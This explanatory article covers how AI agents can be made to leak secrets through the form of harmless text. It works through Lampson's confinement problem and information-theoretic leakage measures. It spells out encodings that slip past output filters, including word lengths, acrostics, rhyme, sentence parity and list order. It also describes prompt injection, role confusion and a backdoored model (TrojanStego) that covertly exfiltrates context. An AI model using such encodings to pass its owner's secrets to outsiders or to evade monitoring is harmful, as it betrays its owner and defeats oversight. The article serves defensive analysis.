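# Covert leakage of secrets through style and formatting requests to AI agents

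## The confinement problem for an agent that holds a secret

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a program that runs code, and that chooses its own next steps. People give agents the passwords, access keys and private documents their work requires, and the same agents often write to strangers. Covert leakage occurs when a text looks harmless but its form, such as the first letters of its lines, reveals something its reader must not learn. The general problem is how to ensure that a program that reads a secret cannot pass it to an unauthorised party by any route. Computer scientists have studied this since 1973 as the confinement problem.

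Suppose an assistant answers messages for a guesthouse. The owner has given it the front door code, 4713, to send to guests on the day they arrive, and has told it never to reveal the code to anyone else. A stranger writes in and asks for a short poem about the sea, with a rule for how many words go in each line. If the model follows the rule, the four lines have four, seven, one and three words, and the stranger can recover the code by counting them. The poem contains no digits and doesn't mention a door, so a filter that searches outgoing messages for "4713" finds nothing, and the owner, glancing at the poem, probably wouldn't notice anything either.

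### What the model reads and where its words go

A language model's context is all the text it reads before it writes, which here includes the owner's instructions, the stranger's message, any documents and the door code. A tool is a function that ordinary software runs at the model's request; the software then adds the result to the context. A sink is a point where data leaves the system. The reply to the stranger is a sink, and so is a web request, because the address of the requested page can contain data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) pairs the sink with a source, which is a way for an outsider to influence the system. An attacker needs both. In most of the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT, the attacker tries to convince the assistant to send secret information from a conversation to a third party. At the guesthouse, a single exchange gives the stranger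 both, since the stranger's message is a source and the reply is a sink.

The model receives the whole context as one stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers add tags to mark who wrote what, and they train the model to rank the owner's text above a stranger's. But the tags are weak, and a passage's style can outweigh them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers on a model's internal activations to recognise which tag enclosed a piece of text. In a conversation about gardening, passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, both under the correct tags and after the researchers had tagged the entire conversation as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secrets, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of roles was lowest to 70% where it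 was highest.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text from an untrusted party that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its owner. The text may arrive in a message, as the stranger's does, or in a web page or document that the agent opens later. Large companies can do this too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company had been sending agents prompts designed to obtain local data and operating instructions. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse, and it says it will stop sending them.

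SQL injection, an older attack than prompt injection, smuggles commands into a database through a form field. Programmers can eliminate it because a database can keep commands and data apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have such a fix, because inside the model there is only a next token to predict. David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because it holds privileges that its owner granted, and a less privileged outsider can get it to use them. If that is right, a defence has to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what information can leave afterwards.

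### Lampson's customer, service and bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. The customer wants the service to do its work without passing the data to its owner. If the service works badly, the customer can see wrong results, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

Lampson listed seven ways a service could leak a customer's data. Some are crude, such as writing the data into the service owner's directory or sending a message to a process the owner controls. A subtler way is to choose a bill amount whose digits encode the data. The customer cannot simply block the bill, because the service owner must get a copy. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it would be much harder. In the last example, the service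 varies how heavily it uses the machine, and another program measures the resulting changes in the system's performance.

These routes fall into storage, legitimate and covert channels. A storage channel is a file or other memory that the service can write and an outsider can read, immediately or later. A legitimate channel, such as the bill, is meant to carry information out of the service, and the hidden data travels with that information. A covert channel, in Lampson's sense, is something not intended for communication at all, such as the load on the machine. The poem is a legitimate channel because the owner wants replies to reach strangers.

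Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, also applies the term to the amount on the bill. The broader sense suits agents better because their leaks are usually inside permitted messages. The owner intends the poem's words to reach the stranger, and the covert channel is the number of words per line, which isn't meant to carry information.

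Lampson's roles map onto the guesthouse as follows.

| In Lampson's note | At the guesthouse |
|---|---|
| Customer, who hands over confidential data | The agent's owner, who puts the door code in the context |
| Service program | The language model |
| Service owner, who must not learn the data | The stranger |
| Bill | The reply, and any other sink that the stranger can read |
| Supervisor, the trusted system software | The ordinary software that runs the tools and delivers the messages |

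The agent's owner corresponds to Lampson's customer, not to his service owner. The analogy is imperfect because Lampson's service owner could build the leak into the program beforehand, whereas the stranger has usually never modified the model. The stranger instead supplies part of the context, which can act as a program because the model does not reliably separate instructions from data.

Lampson's remedies apply less well to agents. The simplest is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, but Lampson himself thought this impractical. A second remedy is masking, in which the customer decides everything that the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. This can work for a bill. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the amount, and the service can refuse the job if the amount is wrong, much as companies already do with purchase orders.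 To mask the poem, the guesthouse owner would have to write it, which would leave no reason to use an agent.

Schroeder de Witt reaches the same point by considering a customer who can judge only whether a bill is roughly plausible and can no longer produce it. The only remaining guarantee is an upper limit on the leak, equal to the channel's capacity (the most information it can carry per message) times the number of messages. Lampson had already described this as the less demanding alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage.

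### Three ways a secret gets out

The stranger's poem depends on a request that tricks the model into encoding the door code. The model's only flaw is the usual confusion over who wrote what. Owners who anticipate such requests try to forbid them by name. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave each model they tested a random 16-character code and a standing instruction never to reveal it, including through prose, poetry, metaphor, translation, riddles, acrostics or games. Any such list is weak because it covers only the forms its author thought of.

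A model can also leak secrets because someone tampered with it before its owner installed it. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who takes a freely available model, trains it further so that its ordinary prose encodes material from its context, and publishes it as a tool for summaries or email replies. A company downloads it and uses it on confidential documents. The attacker can then recover material from the company's published reports, or from its reply to an innocent email, without making any special request. Of the three ways out, this is the closest to Lampson's dishonest service. In a public request for information, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) warns that agents may be open to both hijacking and backdoor attacks.

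The last way a secret can leak requires an attentive reader but no attacker. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* that irrelevant details in a prompt influence what models write, and called this semantic leakage. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested whether it gives secrets away. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but one story written with "violin" as the secret featured a slender stringed instrument of warm amber wood. When a second model was given a word and two stories, it matched the word to the correct story up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

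When told to avoid every association with the secret, most of the models overcorrected. With "patience" as the secret, one wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety. The guesser's accuracy fell far below 50%, but an attacker who notices the pattern can reverse the guesses. Short jokes did not reveal the secret, largely because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret was.

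Holtzman and West used words with many associations. A random door code has few, so this kind of leak probably matters more for private facts than for credentials. In one of their examples, a financial assistant is told not to mention that the company is short of capital, but its report on an unrelated subject is full of phrases about running out of money.

The right defence depends on the cause of the leak. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests doesn't stop one that leaks without being asked, and a model can still be tricked even if its origin has been checked. Limiting how much the output can depend on the secret would work in all three cases.

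### Side channels, steganography and jailbreaks

In hardware security, *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) separates covert channels from side channels by intent. The sender and receiver are both malicious in a covert-channel attack, while the sender in a side-channel attack is a victim who leaks information unintentionally. The glossary entry *covert channel* from NIST, the US standards institute, likewise requires "two cooperating entities". An agent tricked into writing the poem fits neither category neatly, because it encodes the code as requested but works for the victim.

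*Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) more usefully defines a side channel as a covert channel without a colluding sender. A colluding sender can always get at least as much through, so the covert channel's capacity is an upper limit on the side channel's, and closing the covert channel also closes the side channel. For an agent, this means assuming that the model is trying to leak the secret and asking how much it could send.

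*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes a side channel that leaks information even though nobody has asked the model to encode anything. Chat services encrypt their replies but send them in pieces, and anyone on the network can see the size and timing of each piece. McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to pick out conversations about money laundering from this information alone. They tested 28 models and projected that, for 17 of them, a classifier could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm when there were 10,000 other conversations for every target.

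Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocuous. Two friends who agree that "big" means 0 and "large" means 1 can exchange bits in letters that look ordinary. The poem uses the same technique, except that the agent is hiding its owner's secret rather than its own message, and hiding it from the owner.

A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its safety training forbids, such as instructions for a violent act. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from leaks of a protected value. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that looks for dangerous content would miss a four-digit secret hidden in a poem about the sea. Both the digits and the poem are harmless in themselves.

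### The attacker, and how much there is to lose

The attacker considered here chooses the request, knows how the defence works and sees the output, but cannot read the context. Choosing the request includes planting text in a page that the agent will open. The output is anything that reaches a sink the attacker can read, over as many requests as the defence allows. The most demanding assumption is that the attacker knows the defence, because it rules out filters that work only until someone studies them. David C gives another reason to distrust such filters, which is that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack that a list of bad phrases would block. An attacker who had tampered with the model beforehand would be stronger than the one assumed here, and would immediately defeat a defence that relies on the model's good behaviour.

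Zoppi Serpa and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who can send any message and adapt to refusals, but they count a success only when the exact code appears in a reply. A poem that leaked the code 4713 through lines of 4, 7, 1 and 3 words would not count. Counting such leaks requires measuring how much information a reply reveals about the code, rather than searching for the code itself.

Information is measured in bits. Seeing how a fair coin landed gives one bit, because it settles a choice between two equally likely outcomes. Identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, roughly the number of halvings needed to reduce the set to one item. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, or about 13.3 bits, so it takes fourteen yes-or-no answers to be sure of finding it. If a reply gives away one full bit, the stranger still faces 5,000 candidates. Lampson's restricted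 bill can carry tens of bits, so a single invoice could leak the whole door code.

But bits measure information, not damage. Suppose the context also shows whether the guesthouse is empty this week. That is at most one bit, yet a burglar may want it more than the first digit of the code. Schroeder de Witt uses this to argue that a sender able to reason about consequences will use whatever capacity remains to leak the most damaging fact, so a small limit on leakage does not necessarily keep the harm small.

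Perfect confinement is easy if the agent doesn't have to be useful. An agent that never answers strangers cannot leak to them, and neither can one that sends everybody the same fixed sentence whatever the secret is. Defences that leave the agent able to work also reduce its usefulness, sometimes sharply. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) reports that CaMeL, a leading defence that keeps trusted and untrusted data apart, loses half its usefulness on a set of banking tasks when its policy checks are on. The paper's own agent, with enforcement always on, did about as well on those tasks as CaMeL did without the checks, so the loss depends on the design. What could guarantee that an agent keeps its secret while still writing to strangers, and how much less useful would the guarantee make it?

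## How a request about form turns text into a code

The guesthouse poem revealed the door code because a different code would have required a different poem. The first line needs four words if the code is 4713 and five if it is 5713. If the stranger had asked only for four lines, the same poem would have been a correct answer for any code, and counting its words would have revealed nothing.

Each possible secret s has a set V(s) of texts that satisfy the request when the secret is s. The request is secret-dependent if V(s) differs for at least two secrets. An attacker who receives a text t keeps only the secrets whose sets contain t. If one secret remains, the text encodes the whole secret. If 40 of 10,000 equally likely secrets remain, the text has leaked log₂(10,000/40), or about 8 bits, assuming the model was equally likely to write t for each of the 40. In a secret-dependent style request,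 the secret determines the form of the text, such as its word lengths, initials or rhymes, and leaves the subject free.

The attacker benefits when many texts fit the same secret, because the model can pick one that reads naturally. The attacker has a problem only when one text fits several secrets.

V(s) describes what a request requires, but a model may refuse or make mistakes. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a model as a function that maps a prompt and a context to a probability distribution over texts. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) similarly describes computer systems in general as channels from a secret input to a public output. The attacker starts with beliefs about the secret and updates them after seeing the output. On this view, a leak occurs whenever the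 distribution of replies changes with the secret.

A request for four lines doesn't require the text to change with the secret, so the rule itself leaks nothing. But the model still has to choose among four-line texts, and the secret can influence that choice, as it did in the stories Holtzman and West collected. A rigid form seems to leave less room for this influence. When Holtzman and West asked for five-paragraph essays instead of stories, guesses about the secret stayed near chance for four of the five models.

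### Four carriers and how to decode them

**Word lengths.** Suppose the code is 4263 and the agent writes "Rain is coming now." The words have 4, 2, 6 and 3 letters, so the attacker recovers the code by counting. No word has zero letters, but the attacker can decide beforehand that a ten-letter word means 0. Without such a rule, the agent might skip the digit, and the code 4063 would produce three words of 4, 6 and 3 letters. An attacker who knows that the code has four digits can tell that a 0 is missing but not where it belongs. The candidates are 0463, 4063, 4603 and 4630, so the text still leaks about 11.3 of the code's 13.3 bits.

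The digit 1 is awkward to encode because "a" and "I" are the only common English words with one letter. Apostrophes also cause trouble, because "isn't" has four letters but five characters. In one of their attacks, Fairoze and colleagues used the number of exclamation marks instead of words. Zero is then easy to write, but the attacker can't distinguish it from a reply in which the model ignored the request.

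**First letters.** Suppose the secret is the word FERN, and the agent writes this verse:

> Fog is lifting off the bay,
> Every boat is dry,
> Rooks are circling round the tower,
> Noon is drifting by.

The first letters of the lines spell the secret. Lines of verse conventionally start with a capital, so the attacker can't tell which letters of the secret are capitals. If the secret is case-sensitive, the attacker still has 16 versions to try. A mail program that moves the line breaks would destroy the hidden message.

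An acrostic can also encode digits using the first letters of their names, but less precisely. The code 4713 becomes F, S, O, T. F could mean four or five, S could mean six or seven, and T could mean two or three, while O can only mean one, so there are eight possible codes.

**Rhyme.** Suppose the secret is "stone", and the attacker knows that it comes from a list of 10,000 words. The agent writes a couplet whose lines end in "flown" and "alone". The attacker finds every word on the list that rhymes with these. If there are 40, the couplet has leaked about 8 bits, and identifying the word takes another 5.3 bits.

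The figure of 40 is invented, and the real number depends on the word list and on how strictly one defines a rhyme. *P-CoT* (2025) describes a benchmark with an average of 1,200 rhyming candidates per test word. If 1,200 of the 10,000 words shared the secret's rhyme, revealing that rhyme would leak only about 3 bits.

Rhyme is also a noisy carrier. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) found that models often miss rhymes with different spellings, such as "praise" and "days", and group words that only look alike at the end, such as "she" and "blue". The same models write rhymed verse well, so they may make fewer mistakes when composing. The attacker can allow for some of these errors by keeping lookalikes on the list of candidates. If that doubles the list to 80, the rhyme reveals one bit less.

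A sentence can encode one bit through the parity of its word count, with an even number of words meaning 0 and an odd number meaning 1. Four sentences are then enough for one decimal digit. For example, the sentences in "The ferry leaves at noon today. Bring a very warm coat. Lunch is on board. We return before dark." have 6, 5, 4 and 4 words, which gives 0100, the binary form of 4. A four-digit code takes sixteen sentences if each digit is encoded separately, or fourteen if the attacker has the agent convert the whole number to binary at once.

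One extra word flips a bit. An error in the third sentence would turn the 4 into a 6, and the attacker would have no sign of the mistake. An error in the first would produce 12, which the attacker would notice because it isn't a digit.

Any choice between two harmless replies can carry one bit in the same way. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) describes an assistant that tells a joke if a password contains a certain letter and gives a weather update if it doesn't.

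### Why the reply looks harmless

Like the poem, "Rain is coming now" would get past a search for the code, and probably past the owner too. The sentence doesn't repeat, paraphrase or directly imply the code. Many privacy benchmarks use a second model as a judge, and Fairoze and colleagues criticise such judges for checking only for those three kinds of leak.

Ordinary writing also has the features that carry the secret. Every sentence has an odd or even number of words, each with a length, and every line of a poem has a first letter. A filter that rejected any sentence whose word lengths could encode a number would reject most short sentences.

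The owner, who knows the secret, could block only texts whose word lengths spell 4263, but the attacker can choose the code after the owner has built the filter. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign the ten digits to ten word lengths. Depending on the assignment, "Rain is coming now" can stand for any of the 5,040 codes with four different digits, so it means 4263 only in combination with a particular request.

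The request is easier to recognise than the reply because it has to refer to the secret. An owner who reads every incoming message might well notice a stranger asking for a poem whose form follows the door code. But the reference can be indirect, and the request may be in a web page that the agent opens and the owner never sees.

### Clues that add up

The word-length sentence gives the attacker the whole code at once. The couplet gives only a partial clue, which isn't enough to get in but makes the next question more useful. Suppose 40 of 10,000 possible words fit the rhyme, 8 of those have five letters, and only "stone" starts with S. The three clues leak about 8, 2.3 and 3 bits, which add up to the 13.3 bits needed to identify the word.

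This addition works only because each clue is measured against the candidates left by the earlier clues. Clues often overlap. A word's last letter can be a useful clue by itself, but nearly all words that rhyme with "stone" end in E or N, so once the rhyme is known, the last letter adds at most about one bit.

Balashov and colleagues estimate that if each answer leaks b bits on average, the attacker needs about H/b questions, where H is the attacker's initial uncertainty about the secret in bits. A random 128-bit access key would take about 128 yes-or-no answers if all were correct. Each exchange might look harmless to a filter that examines it separately.

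The attacker can also choose each question based on earlier answers. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) represents this as a tree in which each node is a state of the attacker's beliefs and each branch is an answer. Adapting can make an enormous difference, as *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) notes in discussing earlier work. Suppose a stranger can get an agent to reveal only whether the door code is above a number the stranger names. To be sure of the code, the stranger would need 9,999 questions if all of them had to be fixed in advance, but only 14 if each one could be chosen to halve the remaining range.

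### Translations, riddles and random numbers

Some requests produce text that depends on the secret but does not hide it. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to paraphrase its instructions in simpler English while leaving codes unchanged. The model wrote out the secret code in full, then paraphrased the rule that forbade revealing it in poems, translations or puzzles. A request for a translation that preserves the code works the same way. Both requests are secret-dependent, because a different code would require a different text, but they are not style requests, because the carrier is the code itself. A search of the output for the exact code would therefore detect the leak.

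A riddle whose answer is the secret word also depends on the secret, but it carries the secret in its meaning. The attacker recovers the secret by solving the riddle, which is ambiguous if several answers fit. A judge that checks for hints might flag such a riddle, but it would have no grounds to flag the sentence about rain. If the first letters of the riddle's lines also spelled the secret, asking for it would be a style request as well. A riddle about the sea that only appears in the same conversation as the door code is neither secret-dependent nor the result of a style request.

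Suppose a stranger asks for a random four-digit number and the agent replies 4713, which happens to be the door code. If the agent really chose at random, it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving that number whatever the code was. The reply contains the secret, but the stranger learns nothing about it, because every code is still as likely as before. A filter that searched for the code would flag the reply even though no information had leaked.

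Blocking the secret code from the agent's output would create a leak. If the code has two digits and the agent produces random two-digit numbers but never that one, the stranger can cross off each number that appears. After about 500 numbers on average, only the code will be left.

Fairoze and colleagues found that models told to protect a number tend to avoid it. With a two-digit secret, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the protected number at about 37% of the rate expected by chance. A decoder trained on a model's replies could often use such patterns to recover the secret from lists of supposedly random numbers. Other numbers of the same length in the context appeared at the chance rate, which suggests that the instruction to protect the value caused the leak. Open-ended text revealed almost nothing about the digits.

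### How well models follow letters and lengths

The encodings work only if the model gets the form right. This is harder than it sounds because models process text as tokens, which often contain several letters. The model doesn't receive those letters separately, so it has to have learned how many each token contains.

Results from 2025 suggested that models' difficulty with letters might limit the attack considerably. In *CharBench* (2025), the best model, GPT-4o, correctly answered 70.7% of questions about the letters in words, and models found it harder to locate a letter than to count its occurrences. Small models remain poor at counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that the accuracy of several small open models was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models tended to give the same answer, usually 1, whatever the word.

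Word lengths are easier, particularly for short words. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Without a separate reasoning step, the models gave the right length for 97.7% of single-token English words, but for only 46.2% of words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, the figures rose to 100% and 75%.

An attacker who wants digits encoded as word lengths needs words of at most ten letters, and the model can choose common ones. If the model gets each length right 97.7% of the time and its errors are independent, a four-digit code will be correct 91% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because finding a word of a given length that suits a sentence is a different task from counting the letters in a word.

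Reasoning helps because the model can spell out a word before it answers. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, found that GPT-5 broke text into individual keystrokes correctly 99% of the time. On tasks with Morse code and the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, it gave a perfect answer only 40% of the time. But its answers had an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct ones, where 1 means identical, so most of the errors must have been small. GPT-5 used about 10,000 tokens per cipher task, compared with about 550 for GPT-4. When the researchers reduced o4-mini's reasoning effort, its share of perfect answers fell from 38% to 14%. An owner who runs a cheap, fast agent may therefore get some accidental protection.

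The choice of carrier matters too. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models 36 kinds of rules and checked their answers with ordinary programs. These are the average success rates when the models had to follow just one rule:

| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First letters of the sentences spell a word | 99% |
| Every word has a length within a given range | 82% |
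| First letters of each sentence's last word spell a word | 39% |
| Total number of words is divisible by a given number | 24% |

Acrostics are a reliable carrier. Parity looks less reliable, but the comparison is loose because a model that ignores a parity rule will still satisfy it about half the time. Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, followed 98.4% of single rules across all 36 kinds.

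Following several rules at once is much harder. On average the models satisfied eight rules at once only 5.7% of the time, and even GPT-5.5 fell below 50% at seven. An attacker who also specifies a topic, length and rhyme scheme to disguise the code will therefore get more errors.

Errors protect long secrets better than short ones. At 97.7% accuracy per digit, a random 32-digit key would arrive intact less than half the time, and one wrong digit makes it useless. With a four-digit code, even if every word length might be off by one in either direction, at most 81 of the 10,000 possible codes remain, so the sentence has still leaked about 7 bits.

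A garbled secret is even easier to reconstruct when it is a dictionary word. In the game Gandalf, a chatbot guards a password that players try to extract. One player, commenting on Schneier on Security's *Practice Your Security Prompting Skills* (2023), describes getting "UNDERR RDD" and working out that the answer was UNDERGROUND. The player adds that a truly random password would have been hard to recover.

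The attacker can also repeat the request. If each digit is right 90% of the time, taking the majority of three independent replies raises that to about 97%. This doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time, but switching to another carrier might. An agent that can run code can use a short program to check a sentence's letter counts exactly before sending it.

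## How many bits a text can carry

A four-word sentence can carry a door code, but an access key is much longer, and models make mistakes. How much text an attacker needs depends on the secret, the carrier and the error rate. Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory provides a way to measure the effects of all three in bits.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, which is 13.3 bits for any particular door code drawn at random. The entropy of a secret S is its average surprise, with each possible value weighted by its probability:

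H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂(1/p(s))

If N values are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N. It is lower if some values are more likely than others. If 5% of guesthouse owners choose the code 1234 and the other codes are equally common, the entropy is 12.9 bits, slightly less than for a random code.

Mutual information measures how much a text T reveals about the secret. It is the entropy before the attacker reads the text minus the average entropy that remains afterwards:

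I(S;T) = H(S) − H(S|T)

If a reply reveals the last digit of a random four-digit code, 1,000 candidates remain. The entropy of the code falls from 13.3 bits to 10, so the reply carries 3.3 bits of information about it. If the distribution of replies is the same for every code, the mutual information between the reply and the code is zero.

The amount of information a carrier conveys also depends on how often the sender uses each value. An acrostic that spells English words uses E often and X rarely, so each letter is partly predictable and carries less information than it could. A sender can avoid this by first encoding the secret so that all letters are equally common. A carrier's capacity is its mutual information when the sender uses the values in the proportions that maximize it. An error-free carrier with M distinguishable values has a capacity of log₂ M bits per use.

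### Estimates for each carrier

The first letter of a line can take 26 values, so an acrostic carries up to log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, per line. A word whose length can take eight values carries 3 bits. A list of N items can appear in N! orders (N × (N−1) × … × 1), so its order carries log₂(N!) bits. Ten sights recommended to a guest can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so their order carries 21.8 bits if the attacker knows the standard order, such as alphabetical.

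A random 16-character key made of capital letters, small letters and digits has 62 possibilities for each character, so it contains 95.3 bits. The table gives the shortest text that could carry this key and the shortest that could carry a door code.

| Carrier | Capacity | Four-digit code (13.3 bits) | 16-character key (95.3 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of each line | 4.7 bits per line | 3 lines | 21 lines |
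| Word length, eight values | 3 bits per word | 5 words | 32 words |
| Odd or even number of words | 1 bit per sentence | 14 sentences | 96 sentences |
| Order of a list | log₂(N!) bits in total | 8 items | 28 items |

A paragraph of 32 words could therefore carry the whole key in its word lengths. An acrostic would probably need more than 21 lines in practice. Few natural lines start with X or Z, and if only 20 letters are usable, the acrostic needs 23 lines. The 21-line figure also assumes that the model treats the key as a single number with up to 29 digits and rewrites it in base 26, which is difficult without a tool that runs code. Giving each character of the key its own pair of first letters would be easier, but that takes 32 lines. The same method works with word lengths and still needs only 32 words, because eight lengths make 64 pairs, enough for the 62 possible characters.

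In another respect, the table underestimates the attacker, because one text can use several carriers at once. If each line of the acrostic can also have any of eight word counts, a line carries 7.7 bits and the key fits in 13 lines. Combining carriers causes more mistakes, though, because models follow several rules at once much less reliably than one.

Researchers who study hidden messages usually measure capacity per token instead of per line or word. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) gives bits per token as the standard measure, which is the length of the hidden message in bits divided by the number of tokens in the text. "Rain is coming now." carries a four-digit code, or about 13.3 bits, so if the sentence is five tokens, the rate is about 2.7 bits per token.

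### What errors cost the attacker

Errors reduce capacity, and *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) calculates by how much for a simple machine with one switch. Any user's command flips the switch, and the receiver sees only its position. The sender signals a bit by issuing an odd or even number of commands, but other people's commands may flip the switch again and spoil the message. A sentence that signals a bit by its odd or even word count has the same weakness.

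If the received bit is wrong with probability q, the capacity is

C = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = q log₂(1/q) + (1−q) log₂(1/(1−q))

At an error rate of 10%, H(q) is 0.47, so each sentence carries 0.53 bits. At 50% the capacity is zero, because the receiver can do no better than guess at random. Above 50% the capacity rises again, reaching one bit per sentence at 100%, because the attacker can reverse every bit.

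Millen also points out that noise gives no protection if the receiver can predict it. A receiver who knows how many commands the other users issued can correct for them and recover the full bit. So an owner who adds random words to replies to disrupt the count has to keep the attacker from working out which words were added.

An attacker can reduce the effect of errors by having the agent write more text. Suppose the agent sends the door code as 14 one-bit sentences, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. All 14 bits arrive correctly only 23% of the time. If the agent sends every bit three times and the attacker takes the majority, the chance rises to 67%, but the message takes 42 sentences. Sending every bit five times raises it to 89% and takes 70 sentences. The attacker could also have the agent send each bit once, then try the received code and the 14 codes that differ from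 it by one bit. If the lock allows 15 tries, this opens the door 58% of the time.

Repetition is a wasteful way to correct errors. Shannon proved that better codes can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below capacity, if the message is long enough. At 0.53 bits per sentence, the 16-character key would need at least about 180 sentences, compared with 96 if there were no errors. Most people would wonder why an agent wrote 180 sentences in one reply, but the agent could spread them over many replies.

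### Why an average can mislead

Mutual information averages over all possible secrets and outputs, so it can be small even when the attacker has a good chance of learning the whole secret. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows this with two short programs, which work as follows on a random 128-bit key.

- The all-or-nothing program checks whether the last three bits of the key are all zero. If they are, it prints the whole key. Otherwise it prints the number 1.
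- The partial program always prints the last 17 bits of the key and nothing else.

Measured by mutual information, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 16.2 bits and the partial program leaks slightly more, 17 bits. But an attacker who sees the all-or-nothing program's output learns the whole key one time in eight, while an attacker who sees the partial program's output still has to guess 111 bits, with a 1 in 2¹¹¹ chance of being right.

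An agent can easily behave like the all-or-nothing program. Suppose a model randomly refuses seven in eight requests for a suspicious poem and encodes a 128-bit key perfectly in the rest. The average leak of 16 bits per request understates the risk, because the attacker has a one-in-eight chance of getting the whole key from a single request and will probably have it after six.

The average number of bits leaked per query helps predict how long an attack will take, but estimating the chance that the next reply reveals the whole secret requires a different measure. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) tested three kinds of attack on seven language models and found that the number of queries needed was inversely proportional to the mutual information per query. When the attacker could see the model's reasoning or its token probabilities, each query leaked about half a bit more, and the median number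 of queries for a jailbreak fell from thousands to tens.

### Min-entropy leakage

Smith proposes starting from a secret's vulnerability, which is the attacker's chance of guessing it correctly in one try. Before the attacker sees any output, this equals the probability of the most likely secret. The min-entropy is log₂(1/vulnerability). A random four-digit door code has a min-entropy of 13.3 bits, the same as its ordinary entropy. If 5% of guesthouse owners choose 1234, the min-entropy falls to 4.3 bits, while the ordinary entropy is still 12.9. Min-entropy better describes the danger, since a burglar who tries 1234 at every guesthouse will get into one in twenty.

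After each possible output, the attacker makes the best guess available. The vulnerability after the output is the average chance that this guess is right. Min-entropy leakage compares the two chances:

leakage = log₂(chance after the output ÷ chance before it)

The all-or-nothing program raises the chance of guessing the secret in one try from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to about 1 in 8, so its min-entropy leakage is about 125 bits. The partial program still leaks 17 bits. The two programs therefore differ widely in min-entropy leakage, although their mutual information is similar.

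By this definition, b leaked bits multiply the chance of a correct first guess by 2ᵇ. An owner can find an upper limit on b by counting the possible outputs. Suppose the agent can send only M different replies. A stranger who has seen no reply can pick one of the M at random and guess as they would if it had arrived. The pick matches the real reply with probability 1/M, so this guess succeeds at least 1/M times as often as one made after seeing the real reply. Seeing the reply can therefore multiply the chance of success by at most M, so if M is 2ᵇ, the leak is at most b bits.

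The argument holds for any carrier, whether or not the model is honest, and however the owner chose the secret. It takes one line in Smith's notation, because the chance of guessing the secret after seeing the output is a sum with one term per output, and no term can exceed the chance of guessing it beforehand. Smith proves that the leakage is exactly log₂ M when all secrets are equally likely, the program is deterministic and all M outputs can occur. The leakage then also equals the channel's capacity.

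If a reply leaks at most 8 bits about a random four-digit code, an attacker's chance of guessing the code on the first try rises at most 256-fold, from 0.01% to 2.56%. On a keypad that allows three tries, the chance is at most 7.7%. If 40 bits leak from a random 128-bit key, the attacker's chance of guessing the key on the first try is still at most 1 in 2⁸⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10²⁶. The larger leak does far less practical harm because most of the key remains unknown, but three more leaks of that size could expose the rest.

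The bound can also be too pessimistic. If 5% of owners choose 1234, multiplying that by 256 gives more than 100%, so the bound sets no limit. The true maximum is the combined probability of the 256 likeliest codes, about 7.4%. An attacker who guessed 1234 without reading the agent's text would already succeed 5% of the time.

A limit of 2.56% can also describe different leaks. The agent might have a separate reply for each of 255 codes and one reply for all the others. The stranger then learns the code for certain about 2.55% of the time and otherwise learns almost nothing. Or each of the 256 replies might narrow the code to about 39 candidates. Smith discusses a similar pair and concludes that the worse leak depends on the circumstances. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first leak is worse, because the stranger can stay away unless they know the code. If the stranger can try 39 codes,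 the second leak is much worse.

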